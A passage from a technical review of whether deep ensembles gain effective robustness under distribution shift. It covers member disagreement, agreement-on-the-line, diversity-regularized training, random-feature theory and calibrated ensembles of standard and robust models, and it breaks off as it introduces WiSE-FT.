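If distribution shift itself made members disagree more, the variance of their predictions would be higher on shifted images than on in-distribution images with the same average uncertainty. Abe and colleagues tested this with five-member ensembles of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. At equal average uncertainty, the variance was almost the same on shifted and in-distribution data, with a difference of around 1% in the paper's main examples, CINIC-10 and ImageNetV2. Overall variance was higher on shifted data, as in earlier work, because shifted data contains more images on which each member is unsure.

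Some results on artificial corruptions were exceptions. For example, a DenseNet-169 ensemble had much higher variance under the most severe Gaussian noise, even after this adjustment. These exceptions followed no consistent pattern across models and datasets, and the results on new photographs were steadier.

Abe and colleagues also showed that the comparison can detect extra disagreement where it exists. They fitted a Gaussian process, a model whose Bayesian uncertainty can be computed exactly, to 25 points on a curve. Its predictions had much higher variance outside the range of those points than within it, even at equal noise levels.

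Xia and Bouganis found much the same with five ResNet-50s trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Their unfamiliar images came from classes absent from training, so the experiment tested OOD detection, not accuracy. At equal average entropy (a measure of how spread out a prediction is), the members were about as diverse on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones, though slightly more diverse on pictures of textures. Diversity alone detected unfamiliar images less well than a single network's entropy did (average AUROC 0.835 versus 0.860).

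Together with the Brier identity, these results suggest that averaging improves the Brier score about as much on a shifted image as on an in-distribution image about which the members are equally uncertain. This is evidence against a special benefit under shift, but it doesn't rule one out for accuracy. Networks can be overconfident on shifted data, so they may be less likely to classify a shifted image correctly than an in-distribution image with the same average uncertainty.

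### Do ensembles improve on different images?

Under Mania and Sra's explanation of the trend line, an ensemble can rise well above the line under a mild shift only if it gets different images right than single networks of similar accuracy do. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with a larger single network, WideResNet-18-4, that matches the ensemble in overall accuracy. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved the Brier score over a single ResNet-18.

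The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, so the ensemble and the larger network mostly helped on the same images, both in distribution and under shift. Abe and colleagues got a similar result when they compared a VGG-11 ensemble with the larger network on CINIC-10.

These correlations probably overstate the similarity. Both improvements are measured from the same ResNet-18, and either alternative has more room to improve on images where the ResNet-18 did badly, which alone would produce some correlation. Abe and colleagues therefore compared the results with controls in which both models were ensembles or both were single networks. They found no statistically significant difference between the ensemble-network pairs and the controls. An ensemble thus appears to differ from a large network about as much as two large networks differ from each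 other, although the test might have missed a small difference.

### Disagreement relative to error

More disagreement under shift is less impressive if errors increase just as much. Theisen and colleagues define the disagreement-error ratio (DER) as the average rate at which two members give different answers, divided by the members' average error rate. They relate it to the ensemble improvement rate (EIR), the share of the members' errors that voting removes:

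$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\text{average disagreement}}{\text{average error}}, \qquad \mathrm{EIR} = \frac{\text{average error} - \text{ensemble error}}{\text{average error}}.$$

For a competent ensemble and $K$ classes, they prove that

$$\mathrm{EIR} \le \mathrm{DER} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{EIR} \ge \frac{2(K-1)\,\mathrm{DER} - (3K-4)}{K}.$$

With ten classes, the lower bound is $1.8\,\mathrm{DER} - 2.6$, so it guarantees an improvement only when DER is above 1.44. The upper bound limits the improvement only when DER is below 1.

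The two quantities rose and fell together in experiments, with a correlation of at least 0.96 in six of eight settings. Many ensembles of large networks, including 25 copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on each of seven tasks, had ratios below 1 and gained little. Bayesian ensembles, whose networks are samples from a probability distribution over possible weights, had ratios above 1 and gained a lot.

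How the ratio changes under shift depends on how fast disagreement and error grow. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured agreement, the share of images on which two networks give the same answer, right or wrong. Wherever accuracy followed a tight trend line on the probit scale, agreement did too, and the two lines had similar slopes and intercepts.

The table gives their fits. The last three columns apply them to a pair of networks whose agreement equals their accuracy on familiar data, so the disagreement-error ratio on that data is 1. Baek and colleagues note that earlier research often found this equality in networks that differ only in random seed.

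| Shift | Accuracy: slope, intercept | Agreement: slope, intercept | ID accuracy and agreement | OOD accuracy | OOD agreement | OOD ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.857, −0.205 | 93% | 84.8% | 85.5% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.839, −0.226 | 93% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.834, −0.228 | 0.870, −0.239 | 93% | 84.2% | 85.2% | 0.94 |
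| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 0.762, −0.289 | 0.766, −0.266 | 93% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 0.96 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.972, −0.274 | 76% | 64.0% | 66.0% | 0.95 |
| FMoW-WILDS | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.954, −0.121 | 60% | 53.1% | 54.8% | 0.96 |

On CIFAR-10.1, disagreement rises from 7.0% to 14.5%, while error rises slightly more, from 7.0% to 15.2%. The ratio of disagreement to error falls in every row, though usually only slightly. Baek and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the slopes only on CIFAR-10.2, but their test drew samples of just ten models, so it could easily have missed modest differences elsewhere.

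The pattern has limits. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a tight line. For other kinds of model, such as random forests, the agreement line did not match the accuracy line. Baek and colleagues fitted their lines to pairs of models with different architectures, so applying them to copies of one architecture is an approximation.

### What the two results imply for the plot

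Neither paper plots ID against OOD accuracy for ensembles, so the conclusions here are inferred from the two together. The most secure inference is that, if agreement follows nearly the same line as accuracy, most of the members' extra disagreement on shifted data is expected from their lower accuracy and does not indicate an additional benefit.

The ensemble's exact position is much less certain. Take the CIFAR-10.1 row, and suppose averaging removes 20% of the members' errors on familiar data, which raises accuracy from 93% to 94.4%. The accuracy line then predicts 86.9% under shift. The ensemble's effective robustness depends on how many of the shifted errors averaging removes:

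| Shifted errors removed | OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.8% | +0.9 points |
| 14% | 86.9% | 0 |
| 11% | 86.4% | −0.5 points |

An ensemble that removes the same share of errors on both datasets is therefore almost a point above the line. But the share could easily be smaller under shift. If it changed with the disagreement-error ratio as steeply as the ten-class lower bound does, a fall in the ratio from 1 to 0.95 would reduce the share from 20% to 11%, enough to move the ensemble below the line. The two results therefore cannot rule out a gain of about a point, and direct trend-line fits are better evidence.

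The share can also fall when the ratio stays the same, because some disagreements are between two wrong answers. Averaging can often help when one member is right, but seldom when both are wrong. In this invented example, disagreement equals average error on both datasets:

| Two members' answers | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one right | 6% | 10% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 1% | 5.2% |
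| Both wrong, same answer | 3% | 5% |
| Total disagreement | 7% | 15.2% |
| Average error | 7% | 15.2% |

When members disagree, one of them is right 86% of the time on familiar images but only 66% of the time on shifted images. A higher rate of disagreement is therefore a poor guide to how many errors an ensemble can correct.

### Rewarding disagreement during training

If disagreement were the source of robustness, training members to disagree more should help. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this with 574 ensembles on four image datasets. They trained the members of each ensemble together with a loss of the form

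$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell(f_i, y) - \lambda D(f_1,\dots,f_M),$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss and $D$ measures diversity. A positive $\lambda$ rewards disagreement, a negative one penalizes it, and zero gives ordinary training. They tried four versions of $D$, one of which was the difference between the members' average loss and the ensemble's loss.

The effect on test accuracy depended on network size. The small networks were ResNet-8 and LeNet, and the large ones included ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10.

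| Training | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rewarded | Better in 73% of 86 ensembles | Worse in 61% of 134, no significant change in 29% |
| Disagreement penalized | Worse in 56% of 82, unchanged in 40% | Similar or better in 74% of 149 |

On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-18s scored 71.49%. Rewarding disagreement lowered this to 71.10% at $\lambda=0.5$ and 70.16% at $\lambda=0.9$. A mild penalty on disagreement ($\lambda=-0.1$) gave 71.37%.

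Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 followed the same pattern as accuracy on CIFAR-10, so for large networks, rewarding disagreement usually did not improve accuracy under shift. The experiment does not measure effective robustness, because Abe and colleagues did not fit a trend line to these ensembles. An ensemble could lose accuracy on both datasets and still be slightly above the line.

Abe and colleagues attribute this to large networks already being confident and right on most images. If every member gives 99% to the correct class, they can become more diverse only if at least one of them becomes less confident in the right answer. A reward for diversity would avoid this problem if it affected only the images the ensemble gets wrong, but there is no way to identify those test images during training. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble had correctly classified most of the images on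 which the reward greatly increased diversity. Small networks make more mistakes and fewer confident predictions, so they can benefit more from disagreement.

Choosing diverse members from existing networks avoids damaging individual members. Abe and colleagues built over 1,000 ensembles this way, mixing architectures with similar performance. At equal average member performance, mixed ensembles generally had slightly lower loss than ensembles of one architecture. But the best ensembles combined the strongest networks, which made very similar predictions. This was true on in-distribution data and on CINIC-10 and ImageNet-C.

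### Can a different kind of diversity help?

Supporters of diversity can reply that the loss in these experiments rewarded any difference between predictions, whether or not it corrected a mistake. Useful diversity would make members fail on different images without lowering their individual accuracy. On this view, the results are evidence against a crude training method, and a better one might still make ensembles more robust.

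Several of Abe and colleagues' findings support the reply. Rewarding diversity helped large ensembles in regression, where the task is to predict a number and one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. The harm was also smaller with label smoothing, which discourages networks from becoming fully confident. The small advantage of mixed architectures shows that diversity can help when it doesn't weaken the members.

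The reply is reasonable, but so far it supports a gain in accuracy more than a gain in effective robustness. The 2022 trend-line comparison included ensembles of mixed architectures and found no advantage over single networks. To exceed the line, an ensemble's members would probably have to make different mistakes specifically on shifted data, for example because they relied on different features. Abe and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that encouraging diversity gave consistent gains only with small networks or additional training data. If the additional data resembles the shifted test images, a single network trained on it might also improve, so a fair comparison would have to train the ensemble and the single network on the same data.

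## What theory predicts for ensembles and larger single models

Published experiments have tested only some distribution shifts, and they are not precise enough to rule out a gain of about one percentage point. Mathematical results can cover whole families of shifts at once, but only for models far simpler than the networks in use.

### Averaging linear classifiers

In Miller and colleagues' toy problem, where the data shift partly in a random direction $\Delta$, an ensemble that averages the scores of linear classifiers is itself a linear classifier, with weights $\bar\theta$ equal to the average of its members' weights. The trend line therefore applies to it too.

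The ensemble's exact position is easy to work out if every member's weight vector has length 1. Let $R$ be the length of $\bar\theta$. It equals 1 if the members are identical, and it shrinks as they point in more different directions. Write $z$ for accuracy on the probit scale, $h$ for height above the line on that scale, and bars for averages over the members. Then

$$z_{\mathrm{ID}}^{\mathrm{ens}} = \frac{\bar z_{\mathrm{ID}}}{R}, \qquad z_{\mathrm{OOD}}^{\mathrm{ens}} = \frac{\bar z_{\mathrm{OOD}}}{R}, \qquad h^{\mathrm{ens}} = \frac{\bar h}{R}.$$

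Averaging scales ID and OOD accuracy by the same factor. If the members are on the line on average, $\bar h$ is zero and the ensemble is on the line too, however much accuracy it gains. If the members are above the line because their weights align with $\Delta$, the ensemble is also above it. The table shows both cases for an invented shift with slope 0.8 and members with $R = 0.9$.

| Model | ID accuracy | Predicted OOD | Actual OOD | Effective robustness |
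|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members on the line | 88.5% | 83.1% | 83.1% | 0 |
| Their ensemble | 90.9% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 0 |
| Members aligned with $\Delta$ | 88.5% | 83.1% | 85.5% | +2.4 |
| Their ensemble | 90.9% | 85.7% | 88.1% | +2.4 |

The second ensemble is well above the trend line, but so are its members. Averaging raises accuracy on both in-distribution and shifted data, and leaves effective robustness nearly unchanged in percentage points.

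### A bound on the distance from the line

Proposition 1 of *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* states that an ensemble's gap (its distance from the line, above or below) is at most the average gap of its members. The proof, in the appendix, assumes that the members' weight vectors have similar lengths and point in nearly the same direction. Without the assumption about direction, the claim can fail. For example, two members with weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$ each have a cosine of 0.6 with a shift in the direction $\Delta = (1, 0)$. Their average, $(0.6, 0)$, points exactly along $\Delta$ and has a cosine of 1, so the ensemble's gap is two thirds larger than its members'.

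Such failures also occur in ordinary cases. When $\Delta$ is equally likely to point in any direction, its cosine with a weight vector has the same distribution for every weight vector, so the expected gap is the same for the ensemble as for each member. Averaging therefore cannot shrink the gap for some directions of shift without widening it for others.

The inequality holds if the members point in nearly the same direction, but such members make nearly the same predictions, so $R$ is close to 1 and averaging hardly changes accuracy on in-distribution or shifted data. The proof is therefore most reliable for ensembles that gain little from averaging. The paper's experiments don't resolve this problem, because they measure how well ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs, not how accurately they classify shifted ones.

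### Ensembles of random-feature models

A closer stand-in for a neural network is the random-feature model, which Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, used to explain the earlier experimental results. (Cunningham and Pleiss had also worked on the 2022 trend-line study.) The model predicts a number:

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\phi(\omega_j, x)\,\theta_j.$$

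Each feature $\phi(\omega_j, x)$ has parameters $\omega_j$ that are drawn at random and then fixed. Training sets only the weights $\theta_j$. If $\phi(\omega, x) = \max(0, \omega^\top x)$, the model is a network with one hidden layer whose first layer keeps its random starting values. The number of features, $D$, is the model's width.

The model is overparameterized when $D$ is greater than $N$, the number of training examples. Infinitely many choices of weights then fit every training label exactly. Minimum-norm fitting picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient descent also reaches if it starts from zero. Ensemble members share the training data and differ only in their random features, much as the members of a deep ensemble differ in their random seeds.

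There are two ways to add capacity without limit. One is to keep widening a single model. As $D$ grows, its prediction approaches

$$h_\infty(x) = k_N(x)^\top K^{-1} y, \qquad k(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\phi(\omega,x)\,\phi(\omega,x')\big],$$

where $y$ lists the training labels, $K$ contains the similarity $k$ between each pair of training inputs, and $k_N(x)$ contains the similarity between $x$ and each training input. The other way is to keep $D$ fixed at some value above $N$ and average more and more models. The main theorem in Dern and colleagues states that this infinite ensemble also predicts $h_\infty(x)$, at every input $x$. The width of the members makes no difference, provided it exceeds $N$.

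The proof splits the features' values at a test input into two parts. The first is a linear function of their values at the training inputs, and it contributes exactly $h_\infty(x)$ to every member's prediction. The second, the remainder, contributes an error that varies with the draw of features, and the theorem requires this error to average to zero. The error does average to zero when the features behave like draws from a Gaussian process, because the remainder is then independent of the features' values at the training inputs. Dern and colleagues claim the result for a much wider class, including features whose remainder depends on those values.

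That wider claim appears to be too strong. Suppose there is one training input, with label 1, and each model has two features. Half of the possible features are "shared" and have the value 1 at both the training input and the test input. The other half are "training-only", with the value 2 at the training input and 0 at the test input. This satisfies the theorem's stated conditions, and minimum-norm fitting gives the following predictions:

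| Features drawn | Probability | Prediction at the test input |
|---|---|---|
| Two shared | 1/4 | 1 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 0.2 |
| Two training-only | 1/4 | 0 |

The infinite ensemble predicts the average, 0.35, whereas a single infinitely wide model predicts 0.20. The difference quickly becomes negligible as the members get wider, falling to about 0.001 with 200 features each. The example therefore counts against exact equality in general but is consistent with near-equality for wide members.

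### The consequence under distribution shift

Two models that give the same prediction at every input have the same error on every test set, whether the distribution shift is natural or artificial. Where the theorem holds exactly, an infinite ensemble therefore has the same in-distribution and shifted accuracy as the infinitely wide single model, so it has effective robustness only if that model does. Experiments could not establish this for all shifts, because they can test only some of them.

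Near-equality gives a weaker guarantee because the remainder at a test input $x$ has a scale $r_\perp(x)$, which is larger when the training inputs predict the features of $x$ poorly. This is often the case for shifted inputs, so an ensemble and a wide model could agree closely on in-distribution data and less closely under shift.

For Gaussian features, the comparison also works at finite sizes. Dern and colleagues give the variance of one model's prediction over the random draw of features:

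$$V_D(x) = \frac{r_\perp^2(x)\,\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2}{D - N - 1},$$

where $\lVert h_\infty\rVert$ measures the size of the limiting function and does not depend on $x$. Averaging $M$ models divides this variance by $M$. A single model has exactly the same variance at every input if its width is

$$D' = M(D - N - 1) + N + 1.$$

For an ensemble of five members of width 200 and 12 training examples, the matched single model has $D' = 948$ features, slightly fewer than the ensemble's total of 1,000. With 100 training examples, it has only 596. In both cases, its expected squared error equals the ensemble's on familiar data and on any shifted data.

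The formula also explains how averaging can help more under shift without adding effective robustness. In this invented example, $V_D$ is 0.2 on familiar inputs and 2.0 on shifted ones:

| Model | Squared error, familiar | Squared error, shifted |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 1.20 | 6.00 |
| Five-member ensemble | 1.04 | 4.40 |
| Matched single model | 1.04 | 4.40 |
| Infinitely wide model | 1.00 | 4.00 |

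The ensemble's improvement over a single member is ten times as large under shift as in distribution. A researcher who compared the ensemble only with its members would see a striking benefit, but the wider single model would show the same improvement.

For other features, Dern and colleagues compare $M$ models of width $D$ with one model of width $MD$. They report that the two predictors behave similarly with high probability and the difference becomes negligible as $D$ grows.

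In their analysis, the average member predicts $h_\infty(x)$, so the variance among members is the expected squared difference between a member and the infinitely wide model. Strong disagreement among members at an input means that extra width would change the prediction there, which fits Abe and colleagues' finding that an ensemble and a larger network mostly improved on the same images. This variance is proportional to a Bayesian measure of uncertainty only under special assumptions, such as Gaussian features.

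### How far the experiments and the theorem reach

Dern and colleagues first checked the theorem on tiny regression problems. One used six points on a wavy curve and models with 200 features. Individual models differed visibly from one another, but the average of 10,000 models was indistinguishable from the infinitely wide model. The result was similar with 12 examples from the California Housing dataset, in which models predict house prices from eight numbers. Ensembles and single models with the same total number of features had nearly the same error.

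The large ensemble clearly differed from the wide model when Dern and colleagues placed 15 training points very close together. With ReLU features, the two also failed to agree consistently when $D$ was only slightly above $N$. Dern and colleagues attribute these failures to numerical instability, and a smoother feature function reduced the problem. But some of the discrepancy may be real, since the two-feature example shows that narrow members can have an average error that adding more members won't remove.

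They then trained ordinary neural networks on 12,000 housing examples. Ensembles of three-layer networks, each 256 units wide, performed about as well as single networks with the same total number of parameters. The difference between the ensemble and one large model was larger when the networks had too few parameters to fit the data. Averaging such underparameterized networks acts like regularization, which limits how much a model fits noise. The case for ensembles developed from work on models of this kind, including small decision trees.

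The random-feature experiments used training and test points from the same data, so they don't test the prediction about distribution shift. The evidence on that prediction still comes from Abe and colleagues' image experiments.

Deep ensembles differ from the models in the theory. They are usually used for classification, where the class with the highest probability is the answer, so a small change in the probabilities can flip it. Their networks also learn features, while the theory keeps them random. If wide networks learn different features from narrow ones, an ensemble of narrow networks need not approach a single wide network, and the theory doesn't predict which would do better under shift.

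Regularization matters less, at least when it is weak. A ridge penalty $\lambda$, which discourages large weights, breaks the exact equality between the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide model. Dern and colleagues show that, under one further mild assumption, the difference grows at most in proportion to $\lambda$. This bound holds for all inputs in a bounded region, including shifted ones. However, the argument starts from exact equality at $\lambda = 0$, so any difference there carries over to the regularized models. The bound also guarantees little when the penalty is strong, and it doesn't cover other ways of regularizing real networks, such as early stopping.

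### A gain that ID performance does not predict

Other random-feature results seem at first to support ensembles. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves that averaging can lower error under shift even when in-distribution error is already near its minimum.

Hao and colleagues also use minimum-norm fitting with random ReLU features. Each training label is $g(x)$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, where $g$ is an unknown function. Under shift, an input $x$ becomes $x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is random and independent of $x$, and the label still follows $g$. They take the worst case over shifts up to strength $\tau$. They measure excess risk, the average squared difference between the trained model's predictions and the best predictions possible with the same features.

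Their setting is "benign overfitting", in which a model fits the noise in its training labels without much harm. The inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in a great many others. The model fits the noise through small adjustments along the weak directions. Each training example has its own combination of these directions, so the adjustments barely affect predictions on new inputs from the training distribution. A distribution shift increases variation along the weak directions, so the fitted noise affects its predictions more.

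As the number of training examples grows, ID excess risk falls to zero. OOD excess risk does not. For inputs with $p$ dimensions and a model of width $m$, it stays above

$$C\,\sigma^2\tau\left(\frac{p}{m} + s\right),$$

where $C$ is a constant and $s$ is the share of the inputs' variance that lies in the weak directions. Widening the model shrinks the term $p/m$ but leaves $s$ untouched. In both of the paper's example distributions, $s$ approaches 1, so going from $m = p$ to unlimited width only halves this lower bound.

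Averaging $K$ models works on the same term. It reduces OOD excess risk, relative to the average member, by at least the fraction

$$C'\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\frac{p/m}{G/\sigma^2 + p/m + 1 + s},$$

where $C'$ is another constant and $G$ is the average squared steepness of $g$. The factor $1 - 1/K$ is 0.5 for two members and 0.8 for five, so the first few members bring most of the guaranteed benefit. The benefit fades as the members get wider. If $G = \sigma^2$ and $s = 1$, the last fraction is 0.25 at $m = p$ but only 0.03 at $m = 10p$. Hao and colleagues conclude that ensembling stops helping altogether when $p/m$ goes to zero.

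On a plot of ID against OOD error, all these models would have nearly the same ID error, but the narrow single models would have higher OOD error than the ensembles and the wide single models. If the baseline consisted only of narrow models, the ensembles would appear to have effective robustness, but so would the wide models. A baseline that included single models of every width would form a near-vertical scatter instead of a line, as some of the networks trained on Camelyon17 did. The theory therefore predicts that the trend line would fail for these models, but it does not predict an advantage unique to ensembles.

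The theorem's assumptions may also be far from the conditions in which people use deep ensembles. The theorem requires the number of training examples to be at most $p^{1/4}$, where $p$ is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, $p$ would have to exceed $6 \times 10^{18}$, but it is 3,072. Hao and colleagues' simulations also violate this condition, with 40 examples in 40 dimensions. In those simulations, a two-member ensemble had lower OOD loss than its members, and its advantage shrank as the models widened. But the benefit the theorem guarantees comes from label noise, and the simulated noise had a standard deviation of only 0.005, while the shift had a variance of 4. Noise probably explains little of the gain, so the simulations match the predicted pattern but don't test whether label noise causes it.

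### Models that average nearby examples

The best theoretical case for ensembles concerns models other than deep networks. *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly, 2026) studies models that divide the input space into random cells and predict the average label of the training points in the same cell as the test point. A decision tree works in a similar way, but its cuts usually depend on the data.

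Covariate shift changes how common different inputs are, but not how labels depend on them. It harms a partition model by leaving too few training points in the cells where test points fall. An ensemble can help because each member cuts the space differently, so the cells around a test point together cover more ground than any one of them. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly measure the severity of a shift by

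$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\nu\big(Z_X^1 \cup \dots \cup Z_X^M\big)}\right],$$

where $X$ is a random test point, $Z_X^m$ is its cell in member $m$, and $\nu$ of a region is the probability that a training point falls there. The measure cannot rise as $M$ grows, because adding a cell never makes the union smaller.

They work out one family of shifts in detail. Test points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while training points have density $(\alpha+1)x^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a whole number above 1, so they are scarce near 0. With $\alpha = 2$, 10% of test points but only 0.1% of training points lie below 0.1. Larger values of $\alpha$ make the shift more severe.

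For these shifts, the severity measure is infinite if the ensemble has $M \le \alpha$ members, because of test points near 0 whose cells are all tiny. As $t$ shrinks, the chance that every cell ends within a distance $t$ above the test point falls in proportion to $t^M$, while the measure grows roughly like $t^{-\alpha}$, so the average is finite only if $M > \alpha$.

An ensemble with at least $\alpha + 2$ members reaches the minimax-optimal rate, which is the fastest rate at which any method can reduce its worst-case error as the training set grows, apart from constant factors. If the function to be learned has bounded slope, the ensemble's expected squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/(2+\alpha)}$ for $n$ training points. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data at $\alpha = 2$ and eight times as much at $\alpha = 4$.

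This comes close to an advantage under shift that ID performance would not predict. Without covariate shift, a single random partition of this kind already reaches the optimal rate, so comparing rates on ID data would show no advantage for the ensemble. Under severe shift, Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly can prove the optimal rate only for the ensemble.

The paper acknowledges that a single model, the top-hat kernel estimator, also reaches the optimal rate under these shifts. This estimator averages the labels of all training points within a fixed distance of the test point. Averaging random partitions corrects for some of their cells being too small, and a single model without such cells does not need this correction.

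The proof also does not show that severe shifts require larger ensembles, only that larger ensembles are enough to guarantee the optimal rate in this example. An infinite severity measure rules out a simple proof that small ensembles do well, but it does not prove that they do badly. The paper's general error bound caps the quantity inside the average at $n$, so the bound stays finite even when the severity measure is infinite.

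Neural networks lack the features that make this argument work. A partition model predicts using only the training points in the same cell as the test point, so it fails where that cell is nearly empty. A network's weights depend on the whole training set, and the network can apply what it learned elsewhere to an input with few close neighbours. If the resulting prediction is wrong, the other ensemble members may make the same mistake, and averaging their predictions doesn't add training examples near the input.

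The ensemble in the proof also combines its members differently from a deep ensemble, weighting each one by the number of training points in its cell. A deep ensemble has no such count, so it gives every member equal weight, even one whose prediction rests on few points. Suppose one member's cell contains a single point with label 10, and another's contains nine points with an average label of 2. The weighted prediction is 2.8, while a plain mean would be 6.

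Finally, the proof of the optimal rate under this family of shifts covers only one-dimensional inputs. The result is a good reason to expect ensembles of tree-like models to help where training data are sparse, and Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly cite experiments in which random forests lost less performance under covariate shift than single models did. But the result gives little reason to expect an ensemble of networks to do better under shift than a larger network with the same ID accuracy.

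## Ensembles whose members are trained differently

Some ensembles are well above the trend line. In most of these cases, however, one member was already above the line on its own because of extra training data or a training method meant to add robustness. The ensemble can therefore be above the line even if combining the models added no further robustness.

Two controls help separate the effect of combining models from the effect of the members themselves. The first compares the ensemble with its most robust member on both ID and OOD accuracy. The second compares it with ensembles whose members are all of the same kind. If a standard and a robust model together are no more accurate under shift than two robust models, mixing the two kinds adds no accuracy there. Ensembles of standard models with different architectures don't need these controls because no member has a special advantage, and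 Abe and colleagues found that these ensembles fall on the trend line.

### Calibrated ensembles of a standard and a robust model

Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, paired a standard model, which was usually more accurate on in-distribution data, with a robust model, which was usually more accurate under shift. On some datasets, the standard model was a pretrained network with all its weights fine-tuned, while the robust model had only its last layer trained.

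The two models' probabilities count equally in the average, but an overconfident model would still dominate it. Kumar and colleagues therefore calibrate each model first, using only ID validation data. They divide the model's scores $f(x)$ by a temperature $T$, chosen so that average confidence equals accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f(x_i)}{T}\right)_{\!j} \approx \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f).$$

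Softmax turns a model's scores into probabilities. Raising its temperature flattens those probabilities, which reduces the model's influence on the average. Suppose a standard model gives class A a probability of 98%, and a robust model gives class B 90%. Their plain average favours A, with 54%. If calibration assigns the standard model a temperature of 2, its probability for A drops to 88%, and the average favours B, with 51%.

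The table gives mean accuracies over the study's datasets, which include 14 shifted test sets. "Tuned" means the researchers chose the members' weights to maximize accuracy on ID validation data.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.6% | 64.3% |
| Robust model | 86.9% | 74.6% |
| Ensemble, uncalibrated | 89.4% | 73.1% |
| Ensemble, tuned | 90.2% | 72.1% |
| Ensemble, calibrated | 90.0% | 74.7% |

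The tuned and calibrated ensembles have the same members and nearly the same ID accuracy, but the calibrated one is 2.6 points more accurate under shift. How two models are combined can therefore change OOD accuracy by more than ID accuracy would suggest. Tuning the weights on ID data tends to favour the member that does better on it, often the standard model. On ImageNet-R, tuned weights gave 64.7% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for an equal average of the same scores.

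Under shift, the calibrated ensemble averages only 0.1 points higher than the robust model alone, because it does better on natural shifts but worse on artificial ones. On 11 natural shifts, the ensemble scored 74.5% and the robust model 72.3%. On three artificial shifts, which reverse a misleading clue in the training data, the ensemble scored about 75% and the robust model 83%. In the waterbirds dataset, one of these three, the misleading clue is the background.

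Kumar and colleagues predict this difference with a simple model. They assume that the two members' outputs, $s$ and $r$, are independent once the class is known. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y \mid s, r) \propto P(y \mid s)\,P(y \mid r),$$

so the best combination of two calibrated models multiplies their probabilities, which amounts to adding their scores. If a shift weakens both members' evidence by the same factor, the ranking of the classes stays the same and the combination is still the best one. If the standard model's clues disappear, the robust model decides alone. But if the clues reverse, the standard model pulls the ensemble towards wrong answers, and its accuracy falls between those of its members. (The experiments average probabilities instead of multiplying them, because this was slightly more reliable under shift.)

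Even on the natural shifts, the ensemble may be no further above the trend line than its robust member. It was 2.2 points more accurate than that member under shift, but also 3.5 points more accurate on ID data. A line that rises by 0.63 points for each point of ID accuracy would predict the whole gain under shift, and the lines for CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are steeper than that. The study does not fit a trend line, and some of its shifts, such as iWildCam, do not have a tight linear trend.

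The control with like members points the same way. On six of the datasets, Kumar and colleagues also built calibrated ensembles of two standard models and of two robust models:

| Members | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard | 90.7% | 68.8% |
| Two robust | 89.7% | 76.2% |
| One of each | 91.8% | 76.5% |

An ensemble of one standard and one robust model is far more accurate under shift than two standard models. It performs about as well under shift as two robust models, with higher accuracy on three datasets and lower accuracy on three, and its ID accuracy is two points higher than theirs. Most of the mixed ensemble's OOD accuracy therefore comes from its robust member, while the standard member mainly improves ID accuracy.

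This control probably understates how well robust ensembles can do. On four of the six datasets, the robust models differ only in a last layer trained on the same fixed network. Such layers end up nearly identical, so averaging two of them changes little. Two robust models whose mistakes differed more might have beaten the mixed pair.

A single network can also match the mixed ensemble. On three datasets, Kumar and colleagues compared it with self-training, in which a network learns from labels that other models have assigned to unlabelled data:

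| Dataset | Self-trained network: ID, OOD | Calibrated ensemble: ID, OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Cropland (satellite images) | 95.3%, 90.6% | 95.6%, 91.3% |
| Landcover (satellite measurements) | 77.0%, 61.0% | 77.2%, 60.8% |
| CelebA (faces) | 93.1%, 78.7% | 94.5%, 77.6% |

The ensemble has the practical advantage of avoiding the extra self-training step. However, on these datasets its robust members were pretrained with unlabelled inputs from the shifted data, so some of their robustness may come from those inputs.

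### Averaging zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP models

The best-known case is WiSE-FT, from Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. A zero-shot CLIP model classifies an image by matching it to captions made from the class names, without training on ImageNet's labels. Fine-tuning on ImageNet makes it more accurate there but often less accurate under shift. WiSE-FT averages the parameters of the zero-shot model, $\theta_0$, with those of the fine-tuned model, $\theta_1$:

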